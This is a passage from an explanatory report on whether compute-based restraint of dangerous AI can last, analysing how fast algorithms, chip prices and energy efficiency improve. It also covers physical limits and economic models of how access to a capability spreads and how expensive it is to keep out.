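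Catch-up rates apply when somebody has already built the system. If restraint has held and nobody has trained a dangerous model, a newcomer has no such model to learn from. The 60-fold figure is therefore more relevant to what happens after one party cheats or a laboratory's model leaks than to how long restraint lasts before that.

### The price of using a model

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that Epoch AI found the token price of models with the same benchmark score fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

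*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of completing a whole benchmark, calculated as the number of tokens each model used multiplied by the lowest price per token available at the time. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of achieving a fixed score fell as follows.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
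|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no decline at all.

These declines are much smaller than most of Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a lower price per token does not always make an answer cheaper. Their data also include almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's, but begin later and may miss an unusually steep fall in the first years of commercial chatbots.

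Price also reflects competition. A company with few rivals can charge well above its costs, then cut its prices when rivals appear, without any technical progress. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because many firms can host them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute the remaining decline, a little over threefold a year, to better algorithms. They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, equivalent to a 43% rise in price-performance. If price-performance instead rose by 30% a year, as Epoch AI reports, the remaining decline would be about 3.5-fold.

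The price of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length. The cost of training the best model also rose.

Cheaper use does not imply cheaper training, and developers sometimes spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. They can train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, or distill a large model into a small one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each use tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices of use are therefore a good guide to who can misuse an existing model, but a much weaker guide to who can build a new one, which is what the argument's first step concerns.

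### How soon open-weight models follow

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months to a year, and another 2024 estimate of about one year. In their own price data, as of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on the science questions at low and mid-range prices, while closed models held most of the top scores.

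The lag is short compared with the time training costs take to fall. Barnett notes in his 2026 paper that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Publishing a model's weights therefore immediately cuts the hardware a newcomer needs by a factor of thousands. Algorithmic progress at threefold a year would take most of a decade to achieve the same reduction. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

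The lag depends on decisions as well as technology, because developers have to train a comparable model and choose to release it. If a restraint stopped the training, there would be no model to release. Past lags therefore show how fast capabilities spread when governments allow it.

### Why the estimates disagree

| What researchers measured | Yearly improvement | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
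| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | | Epoch AI, cited by Barnett |
| Training compute for a fixed error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Training compute for a fixed capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 |
| Training compute to match an existing capability | | 16 to 60 | MIRI, 2025 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Gundlach and colleagues |
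| Price per token at a fixed score | | 9 to 900 | Epoch AI, cited by Tadepalli |

Some of these figures are consistent with each other. Prices fall partly because of cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues get a figure of about threefold, which is close to the figure for pretraining in 2024.

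The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On the science benchmark, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Models reached the high scores only recently, so a new capability may get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later. If so, anyone who projects a capability's first-year rate over ten years will expect cheap access too early.

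Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, pooled four estimates of how fast efficiency at a fixed task improves, giving half the weight to the estimate based on prices of open-weight models. His central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The lowest of the four, about 9% a year, is far below the others and comes from research that attributes most algorithmic progress to the growth of compute itself.

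### Whether better methods need large computers

All the rates for training compute above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale, so a technique that halves the compute for a large training run should also halve it for a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

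Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute on their own. Together, all the changes they could test made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. After including gains that other researchers had reported for further techniques, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same years.

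The researchers attribute much of the difference to the transformer, the neural network design introduced in 2017 that modern language models use. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. The trend implies about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper that sorts advances by whether they depend on compute, reports a similar pattern. It estimates the transformer's advantage in translation at 20-fold or more, and cites evidence that LSTMs are more efficient at small scales.

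Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency. The move to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text multiplied it by another 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute as training runs grow. Without them, the gain is about 2.6-fold over eleven years, which is Tadepalli's 9% a year.

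Statistics can therefore show steady progress in algorithms when developers are mainly buying more compute. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, but each year's models had been larger than the last. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with the same compute would have grown every year, but a comparison with the first transformer would have shown no algorithmic progress.

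This evidence is also limited, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extended the trend far beyond that size to get their totals for 2023. They also left better training data out of the totals because they considered the published estimates (a gain of up to threefold) too uncertain. But if the totals are even roughly right, small developers have gained much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates imply. The argument for inevitability depends on dangerous capabilities becoming affordable for small developers in particular.

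### What researchers could still discover

Discovering a new method may take little compute even if its full advantage appears only in large training runs. In his 2025 paper, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used in two leading open-weight models, and estimated from the original publications how much compute the inventors' experiments had taken. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a full model.

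Barnett then asked which of these innovations researchers could have made under a cap on compute. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips widely used to train AI. He concludes that caps on compute "alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and that only very tight caps would.

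Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally valuable, though the transformer probably mattered more than most of the others combined. A cap of eight H100s would not have blocked the transformer, because its inventors used a machine with roughly a hundredth of that capacity. But Barnett counted only the experiments that inventors published, and failed attempts and later tests at scale would add to the total compute. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap that once allowed half of new ideas would block more of them. Researchers might respond by looking for methods that work well on small computers, which would be the worst outcome for restraint that relies on limiting compute.

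Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Under a cap, researchers could keep inventing methods, but nobody could get the largest savings from some of them without exceeding the cap. Costs would therefore fall more slowly for people who obeyed the cap, while anyone who broke it with a large computer could use all the methods invented in the meantime.

### Whether past rates would continue under restraint

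The historical rates come from years when companies were hiring and spending rapidly. Tadepalli cites a count in which OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from late 2022. By his central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times more efficient. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling of cumulative effort would take about twice as long as the one before, and the yearly gains would shrink. They could shrink faster if governments restricted the research itself, as some treaty designs propose.

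Before the recent growth in AI, algorithms improved more slowly in many fields. In a 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of mathematical problem, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats her warning that these figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to study problems where progress is fast. If AI returned to that pattern and hardware improved 30% a year, better algorithms would add between 14% and 30% a year, far less than threefold.

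AI systems that do AI research could make costs fall faster. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of such a system, and each gain in efficiency would let it run more copies on the same chips. Tadepalli models whether this loop could keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. He finds that AI would have to take over new research tasks fast enough and become cheaper to run fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not a probability. Slow efficiency gains were the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which might be a serious bottleneck.

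The dependence on scale could also hold back automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers might then find many improvements that nobody could use until larger computers existed. If a restraint capped training compute but permitted automated research, its effectiveness would depend heavily on how close reality is to that case.

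### How long one consumer chip stays too weak

The different rates imply very different answers to how long restraint can last. The calculation here uses assumed rates and is not a forecast. Suppose a dangerous system takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and restraint becomes unenforceable once training takes 10²² FLOP, which a consumer chip performing about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do in a year. Barnett's 2026 paper gives a similar example, in which control over compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

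The gap between the two figures is a factor of 50,000. Better algorithms can close it by lowering the compute required, and better hardware by letting one affordable chip do more. If the total gain is a factor of *g* each year, the gap closes in ln(50,000)/ln(*g*) years.

| Assumed yearly gain | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|
| Algorithms 60-fold | 2.6 |
| Algorithms 6-fold | 6 |
| Algorithms 3-fold | 10 |
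| Algorithms 3-fold and hardware 30% | 8 |
| Algorithms 14% to 30% and hardware 30% | 21 to 27 |
| Algorithms 9% and hardware 30% | 31 |
| Algorithms frozen and hardware 30% | 41 |

A richer violator with a thousand hidden chips would need only a 50-fold gain, which would take about three and a half years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 15 years if algorithms were frozen and hardware improved 30% a year. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so the starting figure is also a guess. The wait depends on that guess less than one might expect. If the system needed ten times more compute, the wait would be about two years longer with algorithms improving threefold a year and nine years longer with only hardware improving.

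If algorithms keep improving at roughly their recent rates, control over compute might last for years but probably not for decades. That could be enough for a delay while researchers work on safety. If algorithms improved slowly or not at all, the same control could last for a generation.

One chip would remain insufficient for a century only if the combined gain from algorithms and hardware stayed below about 11% a year. For a thousand years, the limit is about 1%. Hardware alone has been improving by 30% a year, so even a permanent halt to algorithmic research would not protect this kind of restraint for a century unless chips also improved more slowly, either because governments intervened or because chips reached physical or economic limits.

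## Physical and economic limits on further cost decline

Costs cannot fall forever, because every computation uses some energy and chips cost money. These limits help restraint only if they keep a dangerous system too expensive for most actors. A minimum cost of a billion dollars would do that, but a few thousand dollars would not.

### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer published the best-known physical limit on computing. It applies to erasing information and follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

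A memory cell that holds one bit is in one of two physical states. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The cell's entropy therefore falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, which means that erasing the bit releases heat of at least

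*Q* = *kT* ln 2.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation a civilization's energy could support, expresses this limit as about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times what current chips achieve. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026)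 calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

Even Landauer's bound is not an absolute limit, because it applies only to information that the computer destroys. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) calculates the bound for one step of an AI model that overwrites its internal state, counting only the part of the old state that nobody could reconstruct from the new one. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the bound implies for ordinary chips. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate a more remote limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of matter, which is too high to matter for AI policy.

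### The ceiling for present chips

Today's chips will hit limits on their energy efficiency long before they reach Landauer's bound. They use CMOS technology, in which a transistor switches by charging or discharging a tiny capacitor, and almost all of the stored energy turns into heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient such chips could become. They calculated the energy needed for one operation on 4-bit numbers, because lower precision takes less energy and neural networks can be trained with as few as 4 bits.

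Part of that energy goes into the transistors. To store a bit reliably, a transistor needs roughly ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy, and the researchers used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during an operation, so they took 30 switches as the minimum. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number of switches to 3,000.

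The rest of the energy goes mainly into charging the wires, which run for kilometers inside a modern chip. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length, its capacitance per centimeter and the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk, but the capacitance of a centimeter of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The researchers assumed that engineers might cut this capacitance by up to a factor of ten, shorten the wires, and lower the voltage from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

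Drawing values at random from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the equivalent figure is 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at that precision, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so a limit anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace chips would reach a 207-fold improvement in about 21 years.

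The newer *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that efficiency gains are flattening and puts the minimum for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, only about seven times better than the H100. It cites the 2023 estimate in support, but that estimate works out at 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one, so the reason for the higher figure is unclear.

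Ho and colleagues excluded several technologies that might avoid the ceiling, including analog computing, optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover the energy stored in their capacitors. Their figure therefore applies only to the way of building computers that has dominated the industry for decades.

The ceiling on efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get, because running chips takes electricity. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. If chips were free and 207 times more efficient, the same computation would cost about $15 instead of $33,000, a 2,300-fold reduction. At a 30% annual improvement in price-performance, that reduction would take about 30 years.

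### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is evidence that intelligence does not require a lot of power. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the cortex still outperforms AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition, even though the hardware draws several hundred to several thousand watts.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate, in FLOP, how much computation a brain's abilities require. One estimates what a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Another uses Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit. A 20-watt brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if each operation erases at least one bit, it cannot perform more operations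 than that. Carlsmith does not consider this method airtight, but thinks the answer probably lies below such limits. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so if the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain is right, a thirty-year-old has learned everything they know with about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumed in the previous section for a dangerous system. Buying 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $210,000 at the 2023 price of an H100 and its electricity. If somebody found a training method as efficient as human learning, a small group could afford to use it on existing chips.

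The most common objection to this comparison is that natural selection shaped the structure and instincts of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so childhood resembles only the last stage of training and the 10²⁴ figure leaves out nearly all of the computation. But the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's hundred trillion or so connections. Evolution must have supplied something more like a good design and a set of learning rules than a trained model. Finding an equivalent design could be very expensive, but after the first group found it, anyone who read about it could use it without repeating the search.

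Children also learn by moving, touching things, seeing what happens and asking adults about it, so they can get the experience they need when they need it. An AI model trained on text gets far more words than a child does, but far less of other kinds of experience. If efficient learning depends on interacting with the world, developers might have to pay for robots, simulations or experiments as well as computation, and these may not get cheaper as fast as computation does.

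The estimate could also be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible and says neuroscientists have no consensus. Over thirty years, that range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. One consumer chip could do that much computation in a year at the low end, while the high end would cost about $20 million. Carlsmith's range covers only the computation needed to run a system as capable as a brain. He warns that training one usually takes much more, and that the right software may be very hard to create.

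Finally, the brain comparison suggests that human-level ability could be cheap, but it gives no direct figure for systems far beyond that level. Still, one H100 provides about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the estimate used for the brain, so anyone who could train a human-level system could run many copies of it.

### How far better methods could go

Algorithms have limits too, and for some problems computer scientists know exactly what they are. A lower bound is a number of steps that no method can beat. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, uses sorting as an example. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orders. Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Any program that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. For 1,000 items,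 that is about 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small pieces of a list and then combines them, already achieves this rate, so no other method that sorts by comparing items can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains all the exact methods for solving one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a much faster method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially with problem size. The typical family improved 15% a year for problems with a million inputs and 28% a year for problems with a billion. These gains came in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly.

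Algorithmic progress can reach a limit, as it has for the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method takes about *n*³ steps and the best takes about *n*. For a list of a million numbers, this is a trillion-fold improvement, which the Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares with a 30,000-fold gain in hardware over thirty years. The best method dates from 1982, and no later method can improve on its rate of growth, because a program has to read every number at least once.

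Researchers improved 33% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s but only 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms could not be improved further, that the easy discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods. Liu found considerable support for the first explanation. She compared the best algorithm in each of the 113 families with its lower bound, and 64% had reached it, at least in how their running time grows with problem size. Another 15% were close. Some of these bounds depend on unproven conjectures that most computer scientists believe. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of optimal families lower, at around half.

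Nobody can work out the least computation needed to train an AI model, as can be done for sorting, so there is no known minimum to compare with the amount used today.

Lower bounds apply to problems with a precise definition of a correct answer, and nobody can define exactly what a model should learn from a trillion words of text. A neural network also gives approximate answers, which can take far less work than exact ones. The best exact methods for finding a salesman's shortest route through a million cities would take centuries, while approximate methods can handle 100,000 cities in minutes. Li and colleagues found that approximation had brought large gains for only about a fifth of 118 problems, so they are skeptical that deep learning will find reliable approximations for everything. Their finding is a good reason to expect some AI systems to make mistakes, but it does not set a minimum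 cost for a dangerous system, which could do great harm without being right every time.

Lower bounds also describe the worst case. Training is a kind of optimization, a search for the parameters that give the smallest error, and mathematicians have proved many lower bounds for optimization. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) explains that such proofs typically construct a particular hard problem. If researchers assume that real problems have some helpful structure, that assumption may exclude the hard problem, and the bound can fall. Language and images have a great deal of structure, but nobody knows how to describe all of it mathematically, so the proven bounds may have little to do with the problems developers face.

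Software efficiency must have some limit, because a computer of a given size can run only a finite number of different programs. Forethought guesses that better software could still make training about a trillion times more efficient. It starts with the 10²⁹ FLOP it projected in early 2025 for training GPT-6, which is 100,000 times the estimate for a human upbringing. It adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. At threefold a year, a trillion-fold improvement would take 25 years. The guess depends on the uncertain brain comparison and on interviews about how far methods might surpass the brain. Tom Davidson, who estimated the possible improvement beyond the brain with a colleague, calls those estimates "especially speculative" in a discussion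 of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

### Why chip prices could stall sooner

Chips could stop getting cheaper well before they reach any physical limit if the next improvement costs more than buyers will pay for it. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the trend has already stalled or will soon reach fundamental limits, depending on the measure.

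The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That means the research effort needed for each doubling has itself doubled about every ten years. If companies stopped adding researchers, chip density would grow more slowly. AI systems that can design chips might supply the extra effort, but a restraint on advanced AI could also restrict those systems.

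Chip factories have also become more expensive. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, and an advanced one now costs on the order of $20 billion. The company has to recover that money from the chips it sells. As a hypothetical example, if a new factory cost twice as much as the old one and made the same number of chips, each 1.5 times as fast, the factory cost per unit of computation would rise by a third. Even if the new chips worked well, building the factory would make sense only if the company could sell many more chips or charge more for them.

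Few companies can afford to make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Sellers can keep prices high when buyers have little choice. This concentration also makes chips a possible point of control for governments (see the section on treaty designs).

Memory is another reason that computing might stop getting cheaper. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the speed of access to a computer's main memory has improved by only 3% a year since 2000, while its capacity has grown by 24% a year. A faster processor helps little if data reaches it too slowly. Better algorithms could reduce the need for memory, but nearly 80% of the 118 algorithm families in the study have never improved in this respect.

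Economic limits are easier to remove than physical ones. Ho and colleagues note that the lifetime cost of powering a specialized chip is becoming comparable to the cost of making one more, before the seller's markup. An H100 sells for about ten times the cost of its electricity, so a large part of its price may be markup. New competitors could lower that price without technical progress. If demand for chips collapsed, perhaps because governments restricted AI, companies might cancel new factories but sell their existing chips cheaply.

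### Whether any floor is high enough

The table gives rough costs for the training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP discussed above, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and chips running constantly at full speed. Chips in real training runs average well below full speed, so those runs would cost perhaps two or three times as much.

| What the developer pays for | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
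|---|---|---|
| H100 chips at their 2023 price, and electricity | $105 million | $210,000 |
| Electricity for H100 chips | $10 million | $19,000 |
| Electricity at the estimated CMOS ceiling | $47,000 | $94 |
| Electricity at Landauer's bound | 50 cents | less than a cent |

The economics of chipmaking could stop costs from falling at any time, while CMOS chips will probably not reach their physical limits for about two decades. Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is too remote to matter. Nobody knows how much further training methods can improve, and they have recently improved much faster than chips.

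If chip prices stopped falling now, the larger run would still cost about $105 million, which is too much for a small group but affordable for many companies and most governments. The cost would stay at that level only if training methods also stopped improving. If better methods cut it to a third each year, it would fall to $100,000 in a little over six years.

If methods stopped improving but chips kept improving up to the CMOS ceiling, the electricity would cost $47,000. Even if buyers still paid ten times as much for the chips as for the power, the total would be about half a million dollars. At that ceiling, the electricity alone would cost more than $10 million only if a dangerous system needed about 10²⁹ FLOP even with the best possible training methods. That could be true, but the brain comparison suggests that human-level ability, at least, needs far less.

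The CMOS ceiling matters more for the single consumer chip in the previous section, which had to become 50,000 times more productive before it could train the assumed system in a year. If that chip is about as efficient as an H100 and its power draw stays the same, a 207-fold gain leaves it about 240 times too slow. The earlier estimate of 41 years, which assumed that training methods did not improve, therefore requires a new kind of chip. But a group could instead buy 240 chips or wait for better methods, which would close the gap within a century if they improved by 5.6% a year.

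## Economic models of who gains access as costs fall

Physical limits will probably not keep a dangerous AI system too expensive for small groups to build. If costs keep falling, the harm depends on who can build the system at each stage and how well prepared everyone else is by then. Two economic models help here. One compares developers with different budgets, and the other describes a government's efforts to keep a capability away from people it does not trust.

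### Why leaders stay ahead while access spreads

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, which brings a fixed capability within reach of more actors, and a performance effect, which lets every actor reach higher performance with the same money. Rich developers benefit from the performance effect too, so the frontier keeps advancing while others catch up to where it used to be.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A large company spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller firm spends $10 million and a hobbyist spends $10,000. Their budgets stay fixed, but what a dollar of training achieves grows tenfold every two years. Dangerous capability X requires training that would cost $10 billion at year-0 prices. A more dangerous capability, Y, requires $1 trillion worth. The table shows how much training each of the three can afford, valued at year-0 prices.

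| Year | Large company | Smaller firm | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion (reaches X) | $100 million | $100,000 |
| 6 | $1 trillion (reaches Y) | $10 billion (reaches X) | $10 million |
| 10 | $100 trillion | $1 trillion (reaches Y) | $1 billion |
| 12 | $1,000 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion (reaches X) |

The company reaches X four years before the firm and ten years before the hobbyist, and it can always afford 100 times as much training as the firm. In general, if the leader's budget is *R* times a follower's and training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, the follower reaches X after a delay of ln(*R*)/ln(*g*) years. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay, even though the leader's advantage in training stays the same. If efficiency rose tenfold every year instead of every two years, the firm would be two years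 behind.

If the company had spent $10 billion from the start, it would have reached X in year 0, six years before the firm, but the firm would still have reached it in year 6. Higher spending at the frontier gives everyone else a longer warning only because the danger begins sooner.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually encounter new dangers first, so governments should watch them especially closely. They note that specialized models are an exception, because these can take far less compute to train. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and similar tools could help people design biological weapons. Large investors may also fail to notice a danger. Performance, such as accuracy at predicting text, improves smoothly, but a practical ability can appear abruptly, and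 a developer that doesn't test its model well may discover the ability only after release.

The basic economic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that efficiency improves equally for everyone and that nobody uses an AI model trained by someone else. In practice, leading developers have raised their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than 20 times the estimate for GPT-3. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes put followers further behind, but followers can catch up at once if they get a published or stolen model.

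A lead can also lose its value when leaders reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. The performance effect then fades for them, and others close the gap. For example, programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times more compute now brings almost no benefit. In direct contests such as financial trading, however, a slightly better system may take most of the profit.

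Dangerous capabilities can also have ceilings. If a widely available model can already guide a novice through making a pathogen that would kill millions, a better model elsewhere does not make the first one less harmful. The better model protects people only if someone can use it to build a defense.

### The rising cost of keeping people out

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework published by the research organization RAND, starts from the demand for a capability. Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors have a reason to acquire it as the cost falls. The authorities are still willing to tolerate access by only some of them, so they have to keep a growing number out. Their controls can therefore weaken even if policy does not change, until enforcement costs more than they can sustain.

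A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Ten actors value a capability at $1 billion or more, and the number of actors rises tenfold for each tenfold drop in value, so 100 value it at $100 million or more. The authorities accept the original ten and have $1 billion a year to keep out the rest. The table compares two kinds of enforcement, one with an annual cost of $1 million per excluded actor and the other with an annual cost of $10 million times the square root of the number excluded, which grows more slowly.

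| Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to exclude | Enforcement at a fixed cost per actor | Enforcement that grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | 100 | 90 | $90 million | $95 million |
| $10 million | 1,000 | 990 | $990 million | $315 million |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 9,990 | $10 billion | $1 billion |

If the capability's cost falls by two-thirds each year, the budget lasts a little over four years with the first kind of enforcement and a little over six with the second. Sytsma recommends investing in the second kind. Checking sales at a few chip factories might be an example, because the number of factories does not rise with the number of buyers.

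The authorities could also make the capability more expensive, for example through export controls on chips or rules for renting computers in the cloud. If a control doubled the cost from $100 million to $200 million, half of the 100 interested actors would drop out because the capability is worth less than that to them, but those who value it most would still pay. With costs falling to a third of their previous level each year, doubling the cost delays access by less than eight months, and a tenfold increase delays it by about two years. Sytsma likewise expects such tools to delay access but not to contain the capability permanently.

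In its summary of the framework, RAND says that controls fail only if three conditions hold at once and that policy can influence two of them, but it does not name the conditions. In the simplified example, controls with a fixed cost per actor would survive if the capability's cost stopped falling at $10 million, because the budget would just cover the 990 excluded actors. They would also last longer if the capability became less useful to attackers, policing each actor became cheaper or the budget grew.

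Sytsma's framework is a stylized model, not an estimate from data, so it cannot show how many years real controls would last. Its results depend heavily on how quickly demand grows, which is hard to observe before a capability exists. In the example, if each tenfold fall in cost only tripled the number of interested actors, the fixed-cost method would last almost nine years instead of four.

### Using the delay to prepare

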